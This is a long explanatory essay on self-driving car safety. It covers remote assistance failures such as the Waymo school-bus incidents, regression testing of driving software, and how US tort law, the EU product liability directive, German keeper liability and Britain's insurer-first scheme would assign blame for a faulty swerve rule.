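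Stopping also leaves the car in someone's way. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which first responders had to contact remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand. A fire crew might have to do this on its way to an emergency. Several stopped cars can make a street less safe even if each is safe where it stands, as happened during San Francisco's blackout.

A stop followed by human help can work well. The NTSB says that after the crash near the Santa Monica school, a remote worker directed the stopped Waymo to the kerb. Stopping first gives a person a chance to find out what the car has hit before it moves again, though a worker who can't see under the car could still repeat Cruise's mistake of moving it with a person underneath.

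### Delay, overload and wrong answers

In remote assistance, a person responds to queries from the car or suggests a route, but the car still drives. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person steers and brakes through a data link. *When Stopping Fails* calls for less delay in remote driving and for guidance that a car can interpret without ambiguity.

Even a correct answer from a remote operator can arrive too late. *LAVQA* (2025) describes a car that asks whether a gap in traffic is large enough to turn. If the answer takes five seconds, a vehicle approaching at 30 mph travels 67 metres, and the gap may have closed. The paper's system shows the operator a map on which the danger area around each moving road user grows with the expected delay. *LAVQA* reports that this reduced the collision rate by a factor of 8.9 in its evaluation. The system also makes the car more hesitant,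 because a longer delay leaves fewer places that count as safe.

*FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that decides which cars to help first when many need help at once. It uses short data messages from each vehicle, so operators don't have to watch every video feed. Operators could then help a car blocking an ambulance before one waiting in a side street. But the messages can't include a child that the car's sensors haven't detected, and cars would still have to wait if there were too few operators.

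In the school-bus case in Austin on 12 January 2026, the Waymo detected the bus and stopped, and there was no long queue. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the car asked for help because other vehicles were passing the bus. The NTSB file confirms that three vehicles passed before the car asked, but not that they prompted the request. If The Star is right, other drivers' violations led the car to ask for help when it had already made the correct decision, and the remote worker's wrong answer then overrode that decision.

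The wording of the question may have contributed to the worker's wrong answer. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "no" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. The NTSB hasn't said why the worker answered incorrectly.

The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. A wrong "yes" delays the car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "no" sends it past children who may be crossing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is 90% sure the signals are active and workers get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

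(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

That is far too high for driving past a school bus. A second worker who also answered "no" would reduce it to about 0.4%, but only if their mistakes were independent. Two people looking at the same blurred image might easily make the same mistake. The car would not have to rely on either worker if it waited until the bus moved off or clearly withdrew its stop arms.

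School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised new concerns about the use of remote operators. The NTSB is also investigating another Waymo that passed a stopped Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. That article does not show whether a remote worker was involved.

### Keeping the car away

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a car may drive itself, is the only remedy here that works before anyone has found the cause of a failure. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stay off the roads during school-bus hours. He notes that the company could also have put safety drivers in its cars.

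If school buses run for four hours a day on 180 days a year, suspending driverless service during those hours would stop it for 720 hours, or about 8% of the year. The share of rides lost would probably be larger, because many people travel at those times. Some of them would go by human-driven car instead, and human drivers also pass school buses illegally. That is a fair objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a pause of a few weeks while engineers investigate a known violation.

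A time-based restriction would miss a school bus on a midday field trip. One based on detecting school buses would cover that trip but fail whenever the car didn't recognise the bus. The car also needs a plan for trips under way when the restricted hours begin. If the restriction makes it stop in the road, the car becomes a new obstacle.

Limiting speed would help more in the swerve case. In the ladder example, swerving was useful only above about 45 km/h, so a developer that kept its cars on slower streets could remove the swerve rule and lose little safety. But its cars couldn't use faster roads or make many longer trips, which is presumably why companies don't stay within such limits for long.

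### How one repair disturbs another

When an engineer corrects how the car handles one situation, the correction usually changes something the car also uses in others. In a weighted planner, a higher penalty for hitting a child also applies to the tiny risk of hitting one while passing a parked truck. In a neural network, the parts that different situations share are harder to find.

A toy network might brake when a score reaches 1. The score is 0.6 times how upright an object is plus 0.2 times how yellow it is, with both features measured from 0 to 1. A child in a yellow raincoat has a value of 1 for both and scores 0.8, so the car doesn't brake. Training on that example raises both weights by 0.2, and the child now scores 1.2. But the score of a yellow roadside barrel, with the values 0.8 and 1, also rises, from 0.68 to 1.04. The car now brakes for barrels beside a freeway, where sudden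 braking can cause a rear-end crash.

When Yang and colleagues added a reward for caution in risky scenes, the accuracy of their model's chosen actions rose from 79.27% to 80.14%, but its score for identifying relevant parts of the scene, which those choices depend on, fell from 90.34% to 88.46%.

Ghosh and colleagues tested RAD on ordinary simulated traffic as well as on unusual scenes. This is a version of regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken anything that used to work. In one of their tables, PDM-Closed scores 92.12 on ordinary traffic and RAD scores 92.31, which suggests that RAD slightly improved ordinary driving. In another, PDM-Closed scores 93.20 on the same set, which would mean that RAD made it slightly worse. The difference is small either way, but the published figures don't show that RAD improved ordinary driving.

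Even an accurate average can hide new faults. If an update repairs 12 scenes out of 1,000 and breaks 10 others, the pass rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. But if the repaired scenes involved awkward lane changes and one of the broken ones involved a child, most people would reject the update. Developers need to compare results scene by scene and block a release for some failures, even if the average improves.

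If a car passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate for situations drawn in the same way is below about one in 1,000. But the result provides little evidence about how the car would handle a type of hazard missing from the collection the tests were drawn from. Tests that replay recorded traffic also become less realistic when the new software behaves differently from the old, because the recorded drivers don't react to it.

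Regression tests still work well for faults like Waymo's school-bus problem, which appeared only after a software release changed the car's predictions. Running the complete new software on recordings of buses loading children could have exposed the fault before release, if Waymo had such recordings and checked that the car stayed stopped until the bus's signals were off.

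## Who is at fault in the United States when a rule fails in a rare case?

If testing the software on recorded scenes could have exposed a fault before release, a lawyer for someone the car later injured can ask why the company didn't run those tests. That question has no real equivalent for a human driver, because a person who swerves around a ladder and hits a child chose in about half a second and may not remember why. An automated driving system that does the same follows a rule that engineers wrote or trained months earlier. Its logs may show whether it had detected the child, and every other car with that software would have swerved too in the same situation.

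Tort law determines when someone who causes harm has to pay for it. It is mainly state law, so the details vary by state. The child's family could bring several kinds of claims.

| Route | What the family must show | What the company might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less than reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Its engineers couldn't reasonably have foreseen the situation |
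| Design defect, consumer-expectations test | The car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect | Ordinary people have no clear expectations about emergency steering |
| Design defect, risk-utility test | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | The alternative would have caused other crashes, or didn't exist yet |

### Negligence before the drive

To win a negligence claim, the child's family has to prove that the company owed the child a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm by doing so (Hindin, 2022, *Preventing a collision with the future*).

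A human driver's duty is clear. D'Amato and colleagues quote the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws, which requires every driver to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, whatever the other rules allow. But a robotaxi has no driver in the usual sense. In California, if nobody is in the driver's seat, the legal "operator" is whoever causes the technology to engage, and Hindin thinks this arguably means the manufacturer or the software designer.

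For breach, a formula from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand is a useful guide, although juries rarely calculate anything. Leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding a check for people to the swerve rule costs $200,000 in engineering and testing. Without the check, there is a 5% chance that the fleet will hit a child this way while the rule is in use, and the loss would be $10 million. The expected loss is $500,000, so the company should have added the check.

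The expected loss is only about $170 for one car in a fleet of 3,000. Because every car uses the same rule, the combined risk is large enough to matter, but the company pays for the check only once.

In American courts, it is usually enough that the type of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact sequence of events wasn't. The company will probably say that nobody could have foreseen a ladder 30 metres ahead and a child 5 metres beyond it, but courts generally don't require foresight that specific.

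The two sides will then argue about how specifically to describe the type of event. "A person in the road" happens every day, but "a child 5 metres beyond a fallen ladder" may never happen again. A sensible description is only as specific as the missing precaution requires. The engineers could have written a rule that checked the next lane for people without imagining this child or this ladder.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a computer driver should expect other people to break traffic rules in readily foreseeable ways, such as crossing the street outside a crosswalk. If the company's own hazard analysis lists a pedestrian in the next lane, the company can hardly call one unforeseeable. If it never did such an analysis, a jury may think that was careless too.

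A child hidden behind a van is also a foreseeable type of hazard, but the precaution is much more burdensome, because the car would have to slow down wherever someone might be hidden. After a crash like the one in Santa Monica, the family would have to prove that a reasonable driver would have been going slower than 17 mph, and that the lower speed would have prevented or lessened the injury. The Uniform Vehicle Code would help them somewhat, because it requires a speed that is reasonable for potential hazards as well as actual ones.

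### The sudden-emergency doctrine

Courts make allowances for people who have to act without time to think. Under California's standard jury instruction on sudden emergencies, a person is not negligent if an unexpected emergency put someone in apparent danger, they didn't cause the emergency, and they acted as a reasonably careful person would have in the same circumstances. This applies even if another choice later looks safer. Some states have dropped the separate instruction because juries already consider the circumstances in an ordinary negligence case.

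This doctrine might well excuse a human driver who swerved away from the ladder and hit the child. The ladder is just as sudden for an ADS, but the engineers who chose its response had months to consider the next lane. So although the emergency explains why the car had to act quickly, it doesn't explain why the rule had no check for people.

The company has a much better argument if the lane was clear and the child started running when the car was halfway through its swerve. Planning can't give the tyres more grip, and a jury could find that the car did all that anyone could. But the argument fails if the car helped create the emergency, for example by following the truck too closely before the ladder fell.

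Necessity is a separate defence that excuses breaking a traffic law. D'Amato and colleagues list Florida's conditions for it, which include that the defendant did not cause the danger intentionally, had no reasonable lawful way to avoid it, and avoided more harm than they caused. A company could use this defence if its car crossed a solid line into an empty lane, but not if the car hit a child to avoid a ladder, because braking was lawful and would have done less harm.

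Braking in the lane is legally safer, but it still carries some risk. In Florida, courts presume that the rear driver in a rear-end crash was negligent, but that driver can rebut the presumption by showing that the vehicle in front stopped unexpectedly. If an autonomous car brakes hard for a shadow and is hit from behind, its manufacturer could therefore be partly at fault.

### Two tests for a design defect

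A design defect is a fault in a product's design, so every unit built to that design has it. The swerve rule would qualify, whereas a broken radar in one car would be a manufacturing defect. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable precautions, so the family doesn't have to prove that any engineer was careless.

People who sue may first have to show that product liability law applies. Rustad (2023), in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, proposes extending strict liability to companies that supply defective driving software. These companies now use licence agreements to disclaim warranties and cap damages. A robotaxi company could also argue that it provides a service, not a product, because it sells rides. That argument seems weak when the same company designed the software, but there is little case law on it.

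Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. California's courts also let bystanders, such as the child, bring product claims. Jurors can judge without an engineer's help that a car shouldn't steer towards a child it has detected, but they would struggle more with how hard a car should brake while swerving. Hindin says that lawyers generally avoid this test for autonomous vehicles, partly because consumers may expect a car that never crashes.

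The risk-utility test, which the influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts* favours, requires the family to identify a reasonable alternative design. The alternative to a hand-written swerve rule could be the repaired version, which swerves only if it detects no people in the way and otherwise brakes. In the ladder example, the original rule makes the car hit the child at up to 71 km/h. With the repaired rule, the car misses the child and hits the ladder at 46.5 km/h instead.

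The family's expert also has to consider what the alternative would do in other situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 10,000 emergencies the extra check prevents 8 collisions with people but causes 400 more collisions with objects, because the car mistakes shadows for pedestrians. If one in 200 of those extra collisions injures a passenger, the check causes 2 injuries and is clearly worthwhile. If one in 20 does, the check causes 20 injuries, and the company has a reasonable defence unless the injuries the check prevents are much worse.

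A learned planner has no line of code for the expert to rewrite. The expert could retrain it, but might then have to show that the new version doesn't brake for roadside barrels. A separate checker that rejects paths towards people may be easier to propose, since Zoox already uses a collision checker. The checker could apply D'Amato and colleagues' rule against endangering anyone new. Koopman and Widen consider a similar limit defensible until there is agreement on a better one.

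The company can argue that no safer design was technologically available when it released the car, which Hindin calls the state-of-the-art defence. Blaming a supplier is less likely to work. Trial Magazine, published by an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, quotes a court ruling that a manufacturer may not delegate its duty to design a reasonably safe product. Under the same ruling, the cost and time of making a safety feature standard are factors for the jury to weigh, not an absolute defence.

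In California, part of the burden of proof shifts to the company. Once the family shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Even so, these cases are expensive. Hindin points out that a plaintiff would need an expert to explain how better code could have prevented even a minor accident, and that the cost may rule out a claim unless the losses are large. A child who was only bruised could therefore have a strong case but find no lawyer able to take it.

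### A computer driver with a human's duty of care

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a cheaper route to compensation. Legislatures would create a legal category called a "computer driver", and anyone injured by its negligent driving could bring an ordinary negligence claim against the manufacturer. Under the standard in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen), a jury could find negligence whenever the computer driver took less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would have taken in similar circumstances. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) adds that the comparison is with a reasonable driver rather than an average one.

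In the case of the child in the swerve path, the jury would only have to decide whether a reasonable driver who could see both the ladder and the child would have steered towards the child. The family wouldn't have to find the faulty rule or write a better one. The company could still argue that somebody else was partly to blame. States would continue to regulate drivers while the federal government regulated equipment.

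The proposal also protects people inside the car from blame. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its occupant is asleep, as the manufacturer invited them to be, and the police arrest the occupant. A human driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is usually negligent for that reason alone. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would be responsible in the same way when its computer breaks one.

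A human standard can be too lenient, though. If a car's lidar detects a child in the dark and its planning software doesn't respond, the company could say that an attentive human wouldn't have seen her. The family would then have to bring a product liability claim, unless the legislature counted what the car's sensors detected as part of the "circumstances". A company might also claim the excuse the law allows people who are startled in an emergency. The legislature should rule that out, because computers don't get startled.

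Some lawyers doubt that a new category is necessary. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, has described product liability as a time-tested framework that has adapted to new technology before. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly says that negligence and product law already offer the basic tools for dealing with harm caused by self-driving cars, but that fault may be hard to assign when nobody can identify a single design flaw or programming mistake.

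That exception covers many of the cases in which Widen and Koopman's proposal would help most. Existing law can probably deal with a fatal crash, where the damages are large enough to pay for experts, but the argument for relying on it is much weaker when the injury is a broken wrist. Koopman would keep product liability for its usual role and use negligence for everyday crashes, which seems better than making every minor collision a dispute about source code.

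### What a fleet's crash rate can prove

Another objection is that courts should judge a company by its fleet's whole record, not by one bad crash. Some legal scholars propose a more lenient standard for companies whose cars demonstrably drive more safely than a reasonable person, so that lawsuits don't discourage a technology that saves lives.

Waymo has the strongest safety record to offer. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes (55 fewer) involving a serious injury or worse. Both figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

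These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 of these serious crashes, while Waymo's cars had about 3. A count that small could easily have been different by chance. If crashes are independent random events and the human benchmark is right, the 95% range for the true reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

An independent study also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025, so its figure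 there presumably rests on few miles. The 68% figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82%, because many police-reportable crashes injure nobody.

The human benchmark has several weaknesses. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* notes that comparisons with average drivers include the worst ones. Koopman and Widen add that a new car with modern safety equipment may look good beside a typical 12-year-old car, whoever is driving. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's data comes only from urban roads mapped in advance. An earlier version of Waymo's data page describes its benchmarks as covering surface streets, so they provide little evidence about freeway construction zones.

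An overall average is a poor measure of safety around stopped school buses, as it is on school streets at drop-off time. Waymo has said it is confident that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Koopman replies that the available data suggests the cars are perhaps ten times worse.

The average could also hide a faulty swerve rule. Suppose the rule caused one of Waymo's three or so serious crashes. Without that crash, the reduction would have been 97% instead of 95%, and nobody could have found the faulty rule from either number. That one crash also wouldn't prove that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers.

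In a design-defect case, courts compare the car with the faulty rule to the same car with a better one. A comparison with the average human driver matters only if fixing the rule would have meant keeping the cars off the road. In a negligence case, courts don't excuse a driver who ran a red light just because they had driven well for 40 years, and Koopman and Widen argue that a company shouldn't get "a coupon for one free homicide" either.

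Under ordinary liability, a company already pays less if its fleet is safer. If the average crash costs the company as much as it costs a human driver's insurer, 82% fewer crashes cut its total cost by 82%. The companies' worry is more reasonable if juries award far more against a corporation than they would against a driver, as they sometimes do.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict so far concerned Autopilot, which requires a human to supervise it and so isn't an ADS. The Chinese technology site 快科技 describes the case in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend,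 Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. A limit based on the $43 million would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million. They also argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that punitive damages encourage companies to make safer products, according to Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

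The main dispute is about the driver. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Benavides's estate and Angulo say the jury heard enough evidence that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness. On 9 November 2026, it was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), and no ruling appears to have followed.

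The case shows that a jury may hold a carmaker partly liable even when the driver was plainly not watching the road, but not how a jury would judge a robotaxi's choice between hitting a ladder and hitting a child. A robotaxi has no driver like McGee to take most of the blame, and plaintiffs couldn't argue that marketing had misled the driver. For this reason, Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* treats supervised and autonomous driving as separate modes and proposes rules for when responsibility passes between the computer and the human. It calls for clear limits on blaming the human, so that a manufacturer can't escape liability because it's unclear who was in control.

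### Settlements

Several cases that might have answered legal questions about driverless cars ended in private settlements. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a negligence suit by a motorcyclist hit by a General Motors self-driving test car. The parties disputed what the automated system and the human safety driver had each done, and General Motors settled in 2018. Uber settled with relatives of Elaine Herzberg within weeks of her death in Tempe, and Cruise reportedly settled with the woman its car had dragged.

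Both sides often have reasons to settle. An injured person gets money years earlier, and the company avoids showing its code and test results in open court. But each settlement leaves later plaintiffs without a ruling on whether the driving rule was a design defect or whether the sudden-emergency doctrine applies to a computer.

### Recalls and notices as evidence

A company that has filed a recall can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the fault. Suppose a company's car hits a child in March, the company adds a check for people in April, and another of its cars hits a child in June because the check doesn't work. The April update is strong evidence in the June case that the company knew of the danger.

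The family in the March case may not be able to use it in the same way. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might then hesitate to make repairs. The plaintiff can still use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company denies that. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that the state's version of this restriction doesn't apply to strict liability claims.

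Earlier incidents usually have to be substantially similar to the one in court, which again raises the problem of deciding when two hazards are the same type. Waymo's school-bus recall wouldn't show that the company knew about a faulty swerve rule. A lawyer might argue that in both the school-bus and swerve cases, a car put a clear path ahead of a child's safety, and a judge would have to decide whether that description was too broad. Waymo's recall reports leave the cause blank, which makes the argument harder for either side to resolve.

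Since July 2026, California police have been able to record a driverless car's moving violation by sending its manufacturer a Notice of AV Noncompliance. Before then, an officer who saw such a car make an illegal turn had no driver to ticket. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the process but mentions no fine. The DMV can, however, restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive.

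Several notices about the same mistake could help an injured child's family more than a fine would, because each is a dated record that the company had been told about the mistake. A single notice is much weaker evidence, since it is only an officer's account. The DMV doesn't appear to have published a count of these notices yet.

The same regulations require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles, and a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. A test that short would probably have missed Waymo's school-bus fault. The written safety argument may be more useful in court, because it records what the company foresaw before the crash.

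### The same crash in different states

Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law on who pays when an ADS injures someone. Under federal vehicle safety law, meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from liability under state common law. Those standards also concern equipment such as rear-view cameras more than driving decisions. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, with no federal approval before release, as Koopman and Widen note, so a company can't tell a jury that the government approved its swerve rule.

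State legislatures could still change the liability rules. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee on 13 March 2026, but 快科技 reports that its sponsor could bring it back.

States differ on how much a victim who shares the blame can recover. Suppose a jury finds that a child who ran into the road was 30% at fault and that her losses were $100,000. In California, she would recover $70,000. In one of the few states that keep the rule of contributory negligence, she could recover nothing, unless the court considered her too young to be negligent.

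## How do European and British laws assign the loss?

German law makes a motor insurer pay an injured child first, and Great Britain has passed a similar law for self-driving cars. The argument about the swerve rule comes later, mostly between companies. In the United States, a family usually has to show that somebody was careless or that a design was defective before anyone pays.

### The German keeper pays first

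Under German law, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries that arise from operating it, even if nobody did anything wrong. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account and controls its use, which for a robotaxi would normally be the fleet operator. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), gives force majeure as the only exception. Technical defects and automation errors don't normally qualify, because they are part of the vehicle's operating risk. A ladder falling off a truck probably wouldn't qualify either, because it is an ordinary traffic hazard.

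The child can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. She has to prove that the car injured her while it was operating, and what she lost as a result. She doesn't have to prove that its sensors had detected her, or find out why it swerved. After a crash like the one in Santa Monica, she wouldn't have to argue about whether 17 mph was too fast.

A child's own mistake would also matter less in Germany than in the United States. German law doesn't normally hold children under ten responsible for their part in an accident with a moving motor vehicle, so a nine-year-old who ran into the road would usually recover full damages.

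The law caps the keeper's liability at €10 million for injuries caused by an automated driving function, twice the usual limit. If a badly injured child needed more than that, she would have to claim the rest from someone else, such as the technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can switch off the system or approve a manoeuvre. But the supervisor is liable only for a negligent breach of duty, which the child would have to prove.

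After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims are often slow and often fail, because insurers have limited access to the car's data and struggle to prove a specific breach of duty. If one company both develops the driving system and keeps the cars, as Waymo does in America, the insurer may have nobody else worth pursuing. The company would then bear the cost through its premiums.

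German courts have had little chance to apply any of this to robotaxis. On 27 April 2026, the country's vehicle licensing authority told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for this level of automation, although test projects were running in many cities.

### Suing the manufacturer under the EU directive

The child can also bring a product liability claim. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products from 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date.

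A directive works through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. *Germany* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the German parliament first debated its bill on 4 March and planned for it to take effect on the deadline. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

The new rules count software as a product, whether it is stored in the car or supplied over a network. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi company can't avoid the rules by arguing that it sells rides rather than cars. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the child can sue the importer as well.

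Liability doesn't depend on carelessness. The child has to prove her injury, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike the American risk-utility test, the directive doesn't require her to propose a better design, though a court may still consider whether one existed.

Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. For the swerve, that might include the objects the car detected in the last few seconds, the movements it predicted for them, and the scores its planner gave to braking and swerving. The court can also require the company to present this material in a form that a judge without technical training can follow.

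In four situations, the court presumes that the car was defective unless the company proves otherwise:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- The child faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, despite disclosure, and shows that a defect is likely.

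The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) uses an exploding glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. A car that steers into a child in plain view seems about as obvious, but the manufacturer could reply that nothing malfunctioned, since the sensors, planner and steering all did what their designers intended. Courts will have to decide whether a car malfunctions when it correctly follows a faulty rule.

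The provision on excessive difficulty is likely to matter more with a learned planner. Suppose an expert is 60% confident that a flaw in the network caused the swerve. German judges normally have to be almost certain, so the claim would fail. Under the directive, it might succeed, because the child needs to show only that a defect is "likely", which the text doesn't define as a percentage. According to the preamble, she has to argue that proof would be too difficult, but doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult.

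The company then has to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the car would have hit the child even if it had braked. The people who built the planner therefore have to explain it. A company whose planner is a single neural network may struggle to do that, which gives it a financial reason to keep records that people can interpret.

### Faults that arrive in an update

Manufacturers can usually escape product liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect is in software the manufacturer controls, including updates, or if the car lacked an update it needed to stay safe.

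Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, appeared with a software release in August 2025, in cars that were already carrying passengers. Under the new rules, if a similar fault injured a child, the company couldn't defend itself by proving that the cars had been safe when they first went into service.

A later repair doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. A court may consider a recall, but the recall doesn't create a presumption of defect.

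The old rules still apply to cars that entered the market before 9 December 2026. A software update can bring an older car under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no threshold, an update qualifies if it changes the car's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't cover, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. Adding emergency swerves to a car that could previously only brake might qualify, while adjusting how hard it brakes probably wouldn't.

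### Could a rare combination count as undiscoverable?

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. A company might argue that its engineers knew about ladders, children, parked vans and wet roads, but that nobody could have known how the planner would respond to a particular combination of them.

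This argument is weak for the original swerve rule. The preamble refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what the company knew. Anyone who read the rule and asked what would happen if a person were in the next lane could have found the defect in a minute, so it was discoverable even if nobody had discovered it.

Courts reached similar conclusions under the old directive. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a company whose reusable mineral-water bottle had exploded, because the danger from tiny cracks was well known, even if inspection couldn't find every crack. In 2001, the English High Court decided in *A v National Blood Authority* that suppliers were liable for blood infected with hepatitis C because they knew of the risk, although at first they had no test to identify the infected bags. By the same reasoning, a company that knows its planner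 can fail in untested combinations can't defend itself by saying it didn't know which combination would come next.

The comparison is imperfect because the bottle and the blood were individual bad items, whereas every car in a fleet has the same planner. The company could argue that the relevant defect is a specific flaw in the design, and that finding it would have required searching trillions of combinations. The directive doesn't specify how long a search can take before a defect counts as undiscoverable.

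I think the defence should succeed only if the company can point to a kind of failure that science hadn't yet recognised. Around 2013, researchers showed that changes to an image too small for people to see could make a neural network mislabel it. A company whose product had caused harm this way a year earlier would have had a real argument. Researchers now know that learned systems can fail unpredictably, and under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

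Timing also works against the company. The defence depends on what was known when the product was released "or" while the manufacturer still controlled it, and a company that can send updates keeps control. The "or" leaves some doubt about which time counts, and the preamble doesn't settle it, because one passage mentions only the period of control and another mentions both times. If knowledge gained during the period of control counts, the defence might defeat a claim by the first child injured by an unknown type of failure, but it is very unlikely to defeat a claim by a second child injured the same way six months later.

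Member states may also exclude the defence, within limits. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive.

### Germany's rule for unavoidable harm

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each car to have a system for avoiding accidents. If harm is unavoidable and the system has to choose between different interests, such as property and life, it must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If every option puts people's lives at risk, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. These two rules follow the German ethics commission's recommendations.

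In the simplest version of the swerve, this means the car must brake if it has detected the child and braking would only break a ladder. A manufacturer that shipped the original rule would violate a mandatory safety requirement, so the child could rely on the directive's presumption of a defect.

But hitting a ladder at 46.5 km/h also puts the passengers at some risk. Strictly speaking, lives are then in danger on both sides. It would be absurd to treat a one in 1,000 chance of a passenger's death as equal to a 50% chance of the child's, but the law doesn't specify how to weigh them. The EU's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles help a little, because they forbid a car from ranking people outside it below the people inside.

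The law also leaves open how likely it must be that an indistinct shape is a child before the car has to treat it as one, and whether two people count for more than one. It applies once harm has become unavoidable, so it doesn't determine how slowly the car should have approached a parked van. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, expected unclear points in the law to need further regulation.

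Other parts of the same law are more precise. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must reach a minimal risk condition and suggest possible manoeuvres to the technical supervisor. A car stuck behind a double-parked truck therefore can't decide on its own to cross a solid line. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger people. That would help prevent a mistake like the remote worker's in Austin, but only if the car detected the danger the worker missed.

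### Britain's insurer-first scheme

In Britain, a child hit by a human driver normally has to prove that the driver was negligent. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 removes that requirement for self-driving cars. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident, even partly, while driving itself, its insurer has to compensate anyone injured.

For the child in the next lane, causation is easy to prove because the car steered into her. It is harder to prove when a car brakes promptly but still hits a child who runs out. An insurer could argue that the child was the sole cause, and the Act doesn't specify how a court should separate that argument from the question of fault. The insurer can also reduce the payment if the child was partly to blame, though British courts expect less care from children than from adults.

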